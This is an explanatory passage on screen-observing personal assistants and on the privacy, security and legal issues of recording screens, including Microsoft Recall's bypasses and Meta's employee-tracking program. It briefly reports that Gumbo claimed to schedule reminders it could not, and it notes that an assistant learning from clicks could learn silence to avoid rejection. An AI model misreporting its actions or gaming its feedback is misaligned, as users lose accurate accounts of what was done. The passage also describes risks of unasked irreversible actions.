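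Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Another 21% were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. In one case, it reported scheduling reminders, although it had no access to a reminder function. It also tended to suggest work the person was already doing or had finished. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using it. All five were acquaintances of the team or friends of acquaintances, so they may have been generous.

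### From clicks to life goals

Most of Gumbo's statements concern what a person is doing or likes. Tempo, which Sapkota and colleagues built to infer longer-term purposes, organizes behavior into four levels. An operation is a single event on the screen, such as a search about a footballer's retirement. That search, a message to a friend about a game, and a look at the player's biography together form an action, following up on the conversation. Actions that recur with a common motive form an activity, and activities that serve a lasting pursuit form a life goal.

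The upper levels require bold guesses. At the activity level, Tempo inferred from one author's classical music videos, food orders, health-service research and election news that the author was managing homesickness and cultural identity. It combined this activity with research into a family health-monitoring service to infer the goal of preserving cultural identity and family ties while living abroad. The author accepted this interpretation, but other people might place the same food orders only because they are hungry.

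Tempo therefore starts by asking the person 12 questions about their roles, routine, sources of stress, recent changes and priorities, but not about their goals. Afterwards the person can rewrite an inferred goal, move an activity from one goal to another, merge two goals, or remove something. These edits constrain later inferences, and Tempo's code prevents the language model from overwriting them.

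In the test, 14 people ran Tempo on their laptops for a week and then rated the goals it had inferred. They rated the goals' accuracy at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. They also rated goals from two reduced versions of Tempo without knowing which version had produced them.

| Version | Goals rated accurate (+1 or higher) | Goal matters to me (average) | Set reflects what matters to me (average) | Goals per person |
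|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% | 1.46 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| No questionnaire | 79% | 1.16 | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| No questionnaire, no levels | 79% | not given | 0.07 | 6.6 |

The share of accurate goals was almost the same in all three versions, so neither the questionnaire nor the hierarchy explains the accuracy. The questionnaire raised the average of four ratings of individual goals by about 0.3 points, mainly because the goals were closer to the person's priorities. The hierarchy raised the rating for how representative the whole set was by about 0.7 points, although with 14 people the true effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. No version had the questionnaire without the hierarchy, so the study doesn't show whether 12 answers and a simple summary of the screenshots would do nearly as well.

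The questionnaire also caused errors. One participant had to point out that they were not changing careers to become a software engineer, and another thought Tempo had relied too heavily on their answers when interpreting mundane actions. The ratings may be too high, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as uniquely accurate. Several participants approved goals without checking the evidence.

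Participants found it much easier to see why Tempo had inferred a goal when they could trace it through the levels than when they had only screenshots. They could edit the goals to fix mistakes, but some who could tell that a goal was wrong didn't know what to replace it with. Participants edited only once, at the end of the week, so the study doesn't show whether corrections improve later inferences.

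### Learning when to offer help

An assistant that can describe someone accurately still has to decide when to interrupt them. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built an assistant called Coco that learns this from the person's reactions. It observes screenshots and mouse and keyboard actions in stretches of several seconds, skipping images that have barely changed. A small model on a local graphics card writes a note about what happened, guesses the immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. Coco keeps these notes and uses Shaikh and colleagues' method to build longer-term statements from them.

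When Coco offers help, a short message appears beside a small figure on the screen, and the person has to click to see the full suggestion. Coco treats a click as evidence that the offer was welcome, and a dismissal or no response as evidence that it wasn't. From these signals alone, Coco could learn to stay silent, because it would then never be rejected. So it also reviews its notes for times when it could have helped, such as when a person repeated an operation, got stuck, or opened a chatbot to ask for help. It adds what it learns to its own prompt as written rules. On one author's computer, it had learned by the second day that a visible "TODO" often means help is welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help when the author was filling in a TODO but not when they were scrolling through the document.

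Ten people used Coco for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a correct suggestion, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false one, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed one. The average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six received at least one later.

Shao and colleagues don't report how often people accepted the offers, but the F1 score sets a lower limit. If Coco missed no opportunity at all, its precision would be

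$$P = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.515}{1.485} \approx 0.35$$

and if it missed some, the same F1 score would require a higher precision. By this measure, a user with the average final score welcomed at least 35% of the offers, compared with at least 11% for one with the average score on the first day. The true shares could be much higher. There was also no group using a version that didn't learn. The score would rise if people simply stopped making requests of their own, for example, because that reduces the number of missed opportunities.

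The team also tested Coco on recordings from *OSWorld 2.0*, with a language model playing four users with different preferences. After Coco learned rules, these simulated users wanted 48% of its offers, up from 42%. Coco also found 49% of the moments when they wanted help, up from 17%. But its false-alarm rate rose from 4.7% to 24.9%, an increase the paper describes as slight. That could mean a lot of interruptions for someone who works at a computer all day.

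### Which uses each system permits

Coco uses a person's history both as context to consult and as material to adapt to, but the adapted system serves only that person. The version studied changes only Coco's instructions, while another version trains a small set of added weights. The systems also differ in where the data go.

| System | What consults the history | Training on it | Where the data go |
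|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The person's own searches | None by Microsoft | Stay on the PC |
| Context Vault (in testing) | The app's AI and any outside assistant the user allows | Not reported | Can go to cloud models |
| Gumbo | The assistant, and other apps with permission | None described | The research team's own servers, in the study |
| Tempo | Prototypes of a coach and an assistant | Contract forbids it | Google's cloud for analysis, the user's device for storage |
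| Coco | The assistant | Only to adapt that person's assistant | Observation stays local, but retrieved context can go to a cloud model |

The last column matters even when nobody trains on the data. Coco's observer runs locally, but a larger model in the cloud writes the help, so parts of the history can leave the computer whenever Coco offers any.

### What months of history add

A long history contains three kinds of evidence that a short tutorial rarely has, one of which is messages. Gumbo's most impressive suggestion was a plan for a participant's move to another part of the country. The participant said that Gumbo had information about their roommate, budget, destination and worries about the move, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. The short silent clips on which *GUIDE* tested general-purpose models contained nothing comparable.

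Screen history can also show what a person plans to do, for example through a calendar entry or a deadline in an email. When one of Tempo's authors looked at a family health-monitoring service late at night, an assistant without the author's inferred goals suggested comparing products. With those goals, it connected the search to the author's parents and an approaching deadline, and suggested setting aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish the comparison.

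Repetition also helps show which steps are part of a task. If the purchasing clerk opens the order system once before deleting a supplier, it could be a coincidence, but if they did so before each of the last eight deletions, checking for open orders is probably part of the job. An assistant could then perform the check even if nobody had written down the rule.

The assistant still has to find the right evidence. Gumbo's first search relies on shared words, so a search for "remove the paper company" could miss a message that reads "keep every vendor with pending deliveries", with the same effect as if the message had never been recorded. Vectors make finding such a message more likely but don't guarantee it.

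Much of a person's life also happens away from the recorded screen. Gumbo's participants mentioned things they had done on their phones. Tempo's participants described relationships and health as central to their goals, but the inferred goals leaned toward work. One participant said that understanding their goals would require knowing their life before they owned the laptop. The recording would also miss the manager's phone call about open orders. A longer history may not distinguish two motives that lead to the same behavior. Some people also behave differently when they know they are being recorded. One of Tempo's participants worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp.

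### How a wrong inference becomes a wrong action

A mistaken belief about a person can do more damage when an assistant acts unasked, because the assistant also uses the belief to choose its task, with no request to limit what it does. In the email study, the system treated a phishing message as evidence of the recipient's own interests and gave the resulting statement fairly high confidence. If Gumbo had retrieved that statement, it could have researched the scammer's offer on the recipient's behalf.

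Gumbo offers a suggestion when the expected benefit of interrupting exceeds that of staying silent. Let $p$ be the probability that the person will find the suggestion useful, $B$ the benefit if they do, $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unwanted suggestion and $C_{FN}$ the cost of withholding a useful one. Gumbo interrupts if

$$pB - (1-p)\,C_{FP} > -p\,C_{FN}$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FN} + C_{FP}}$$

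Suppose the benefit is 4 and the harm from withholding is 1. If the harm from an unwanted pop-up is also 1, a probability of 17% is enough to justify showing it. If the action is sending an email that the person can't take back, and the harm from a mistake is 45, the probability has to exceed 90%.

The rule is sensible, but a language model estimates all four quantities from the same statements about the person. If a statement wrongly describes someone as looking for a loan, the model will overestimate both the chance that they want loan offers and the benefit of finding some. An error is also more likely when a suggestion depends on several statements. If each is correct 79% of the time and errors are independent, three statements will all be correct only 49% of the time.

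A wrong suggestion can create evidence that seems to support it. Lumière's experts saw users try out bad advice and took this as confirmation. An assistant that watches the screen could make the same mistake. If it opens a page about loans and the person reads it out of curiosity, it could take the next screenshots as a sign that the person is interested in loans. To prevent this, the software would have to mark which screens resulted from its own suggestions and give them less weight.

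In the 2025 tests, Gumbo couldn't do much harm. It was supposed to carry out only steps without irreversible effects, and the team had switched off its ability to operate the computer because that was too slow and unreliable. Computer-use agents have since become good enough to carry out many suggestions like Gumbo's, so the main protection now is the limits users set on their actions.

Suppose an assistant has seen the clerk delete eight suppliers and infers that the clerk is clearing out unused ones. If it deletes a ninth without asking, it may remove a company that still owes a delivery. Lumière's experts learned to phrase their advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...". The assistant could likewise write, "If you're removing suppliers you no longer use, this one looks inactive too." If the guess is wrong, the clerk loses a few seconds and can reply that the company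 still has an open order.

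## Consent, privacy and security when screens are recorded

A long screen history lets an assistant infer a great deal about its user, and a thief who obtained it could infer just as much. Most private information on a computer has its own protection. A bank's website requires a password, a messaging app encrypts what it sends, and a clinic keeps its records on its own server. But all of them have to show the user readable text, and a screen recorder copies that text into a single store. That store can hold bank balances and medical test results, and it can keep a message for months even if the message was set to disappear after a day.

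An input log can reveal more than video. A password field usually displays dots, so an inverse dynamics model (IDM) could count the characters but not identify them. A keystroke logger records the actual characters unless its developer excludes password fields. Developers who log input to get exact labels therefore risk collecting passwords that unlabeled video would mostly hide.

### Who agreed to the recording

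Someone who publishes a screen tutorial consents to people watching it, but not necessarily to its use in training an agent. Tutorial presenters usually prepare the screen before recording. Livestreamers have less control over what appears, since a colleague's message can pop up while the audience is watching.

At work, the employer decides what to record, and an employee who objects may have to accept it or look for another job. Clients and colleagues also appear in the recording, often without knowing it exists.

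Consent is clearest for a personal screen history, which the user can turn on, search and delete. But the user can consent only for themselves. A friend who writes to them about an illness has no way of knowing that the message will be saved in a searchable archive.

### Microsoft Recall's security record

According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and planned to release it in June, but put the release on hold after the security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract data from an unencrypted database of screenshots. Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall, to demonstrate the problem.

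In September 2024 Microsoft described a redesign of Recall that would be opt-in and include a filter for passwords and card numbers. Recall would also encrypt its snapshots and process them inside an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. Users would have to sign in with Windows Hello, for example by face or fingerprint, to view the snapshots.

When the technology site Tom's Hardware tested a preview of Recall in December 2024, the filter stopped it from saving the card forms of two online shops but not a card number typed into Notepad.

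After Recall's general release in April 2025, some developers blocked it from capturing their programs. The messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 as protected content, a setting meant to keep films from being copied, so screenshots show a blank area. The setting can also interfere with screen readers. The browser Brave reports every tab to Windows as private, so Recall skips them all.

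In 2026, Hagenah released TotalRecall Reloaded, which obtains the snapshots without breaking their encryption. When a user signs in to look at their history, the enclave decrypts the snapshots and passes them to an ordinary program, AIXHost.exe, which displays the timeline. Any software running under the same user account can insert code into that program and request the snapshots through it, without administrator rights. Hagenah also found ways to delete Recall's data, extract screenshots and read some metadata without any sign-in, iTnews reports.

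Hagenah reported the attack to Microsoft on March 6, and Microsoft closed the case on April 3 without classifying it as a vulnerability. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Microsoft's David Weston as saying that the attack bypasses no security boundary and that a timeout limits the harm. Maruccia's *Open-source tool decrypts all private data collected by Windows Recall* reports Hagenah's reply that the tool can get around the timeout by repeating its requests.

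Microsoft has a point, because Windows generally lets a program read whatever its user can read. But in 2024 it said that the sign-in would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the user, which is how Hagenah's tool works. The redesign probably protects a stolen laptop well but an infected one much less. Recall also makes an infection more damaging, because malware that gets into it can take months of past screens at once, while ordinary spyware has to wait for something valuable to appear on the screen.

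### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) on the work computers of its US employees and contingent workers. It logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in approved programs such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code, and took periodic screenshots, according to Entrepreneur's *This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable*. The software didn't cover phones.

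Because MCI logged the input directly, Meta didn't need an IDM. The company told employees that its models still had trouble choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Logging is a sensible way to collect shortcuts, since the labeling model from Lu and colleagues missed most key presses. If 10,000 employees each recorded four hours a day, they would produce 40,000 hours of data daily, as much as Standard Intelligence's whole logged collection.

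Meta said it would use the data only to train AI and never to judge performance. When an employee asked how to opt out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said this wasn't possible on a work laptop. He also advised employees with concerns not to check personal email on their work laptops, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

That advice couldn't protect people who wrote to Meta employees. Meta acknowledged in a document for staff that its tracking tool, MCI, would capture emails and direct messages sent to US employees from anywhere in the world, according to Reuters' *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*. By late May the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it had used up their monthly home internet allowance within days.

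One employee used Claude to help analyze MCI's log files and concluded that MCI also collected code changes, the addresses of visited web pages and clipboard contents, and stored them unencrypted. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details. Clipboard contents would be very useful for training, because they identify copy commands that a video can show only indirectly. They can also include passwords, which many people paste from a password manager.

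On May 12, employees in several US offices found flyers that called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked them to sign a petition, which eventually got more than 1,800 signatures. Some employees feared that Meta would use the data to replace them, and the company was about to lay off roughly 8,000 people.

Meta then let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. It offered full exemptions only to people who regularly handled sensitive information, had limited bandwidth or couldn't keep their laptop plugged in (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). Mark Zuckerberg defended the program by saying that models learn from "watching really smart people do things".

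On June 18 Meta discovered that anyone in the company could open databases of MCI data. It restricted access within four hours, but the first fix didn't hold (Ticong, *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, 2026). The exposed records included private conversations, full prompts and transcriptions, and performance data. Meta announced on June 22 that it was pausing MCI and said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (The Next Web, 2026) attributes the exposure to faulty permissions rather than an outside attack.

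A Meta spokesperson had said in May that MCI focused on how people use computers, not on the content of their screens. The exposed conversations show that it collected content anyway, which is hard to avoid when a recorder takes screenshots and logs keystrokes in an email program.

MCI was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and there don't seem to be any later reports of a restart. Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. It hasn't explained how it used the data, or whether it trained any models on them before the pause.

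### The law on workplace recording

The main European law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a legal basis for using personal data. Under Article 6, this can be consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests, among other bases. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when an employer asks for it. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data and other sensitive categories, which a screen recorder can capture accidentally. Article 88 lets countries add their own employment rules. In Germany, for example, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology that monitors employees.

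None of this bans workplace recording outright, but it makes a program like MCI very hard to justify, and Meta didn't install it on computers in Europe. The messages it captured from European colleagues may still create legal problems for Meta. Article 5 limits the use of data to purposes compatible with the original one. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb told Reuters that feeding an employee's work chats into an AI model fails this test. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither EU employee data nor screen content "falls within the primary purpose of the tool", which doesn't rule out that the tool recorded them.

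Consent can be disputed even when people are paid to record their work. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, whose platform Outlier pays freelancers to produce training data. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports an investigation's finding that the platform's logs of keystrokes and mouse movements could be turned into a video replay of a work session. Four workers had asked for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, received no answer. Scale AI replied that it had disclosed its practices and obtained consent, and that workers themselves switch on the tool that records screen activity, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

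TechRadar's *Simply by doing their daily work* notes that US employers generally only have to inform their staff about monitoring. No general federal law requires even that, but some states do. New York's Civil Rights Law, section 52-c, requires written notice of electronic monitoring when someone is hired, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules, though none of the three gives employees a right to refuse. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, the Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies since 2023. It lets them request access to their data and, with exceptions, its deletion.

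### The law on public video and personal histories

The GDPR also applies to personal data that someone has made public, such as a presenter's face, voice and name. Article 14 normally requires developers who don't get such data directly from the people concerned to inform them. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EU's data protection authorities accept in draft guidelines that this can be impossible for scraped data. The developer would then have to publish information about the collection, including as complete a list of sources as possible, and would ideally let people opt out before it begins. The final guidelines are not expected before the end of 2026. Lu and colleagues used somewhat more than 50 channels, so they could easily list them or write to each owner. That would be much harder for the 4.16 million videos that Xiong and colleagues selected.

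YouTube's terms of service forbid automated downloading without permission. Since late 2024, creators have been able to opt in to letting outside companies train on their videos. Breaking the terms is separate from infringing copyright. In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying for data mining if the developer has lawful access and the copyright owner hasn't reserved the right. US courts decide case by case whether a use is fair, based partly on its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges ruled that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. A tutorial maker could argue that people have no reason to watch a tutorial if an agent can do the task for them. The developer could answer that the agent learns a method, which copyright doesn't protect.

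The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who keeps a screen history at home usually doesn't need permission from everyone who writes to them. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes this history in the cloud, or a doctor whose recorder captures patient files at work.

### What the safeguards cost in data

Suppose the purchasing clerk's manager emails, "Keep any supplier with open orders." The clerk reads it, finds no open orders for the paper company, and deletes its row. With input logging and no safeguards, the recording would contain everything an agent needs to learn the task and its condition, and each safeguard removes a different part of that information.

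| Safeguard | What remains of the clerk's work | What an agent can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black out names and message text | An unreadable email, a search, a deleted row | The condition, and whether the search concerned the same supplier |
| Replace names with consistent stand-ins | The full sequence, with "Company A" throughout | Little, except facts tied to the real company |
| Exclude the email program | The search and the deletion | Why the clerk searched |
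| Let the clerk pause recording | Whatever the clerk leaves unpaused | Possibly the whole task |
| Keep everything on the clerk's computer | Everything, for the clerk's own assistant | Everything, if the agent belongs to someone else |
| Delete after 30 days | Recent work only | Habits that take months to show |

Exclusion lists and redaction remove much of the evidence about people's goals, because people state their reasons mostly in emails and chats, which are also the most private content on the computer. They do less harm to a dataset meant only to teach an agent how to operate software, since an agent can learn to delete a spreadsheet row without seeing anyone's email.

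Redaction can also make actions harder to label. In the "INV-4471" example, the IDM infers the copy command because the same invoice number appears in the email and then in the spreadsheet. Blacking out both removes that evidence. The developer can preserve the label by running the IDM before redacting, but the IDM then processes the unprotected recording. Replacing the number with the same stand-in in both places preserves the match, but the surrounding details may still identify the company.

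Software also has to find the sensitive text, and it gets many chances to miss it. If a filter misses a password in a given image with probability $m$, and the password appears in $n$ images, the chance that at least one readable copy survives is

$$1 - (1 - m)^n$$

if the misses are independent. With $m = 0.01$ and 12 screenshots, this is about 11%. One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 images, which makes a leak almost certain. Real misses are far from independent, because neighboring frames look alike, so the true risk is lower. A developer can reduce it further by hiding the same area in the surrounding frames whenever the filter finds something in one of them.

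Excluding specific programs from recordings leaves other gaps. The recorder from p(doom) filters by which application is in front, but a chat window may be visible beside it. Pausing the recording works only if people know in advance what will appear, and a colleague can send a medical question at any time. Pauses and exemptions also bias the data. If everyone who handles payroll or legal disputes pauses recording or is exempt from it, the agent has few examples of that work, where its mistakes could do the most harm.

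People can withdraw their recordings only if the developer can tell which ones are theirs. Meta said that it "dissociated" MCI data from employees' identities and therefore couldn't look up or delete one person's records. The ability to delete records protects employees more than dissociation does, because an email can still identify its writer after the software has removed the account name. A developer can instead label the recordings with a code and have a separate team keep the list of names. When someone withdraws, the developer deletes their recordings and leaves them out of the next training run, but the existing model doesn't change. One withdrawal can noticeably shrink a small dataset. Choi and colleagues had 14 participants, so losing one would remove about 7% of the hours on average.

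Developers can recover some of the lost context by asking the person being recorded to supply it. The clerk could exclude the email program from the recording and add one sentence: "I checked that this supplier had no open orders." Developers would then know the condition without seeing the manager's email or the rest of the inbox.
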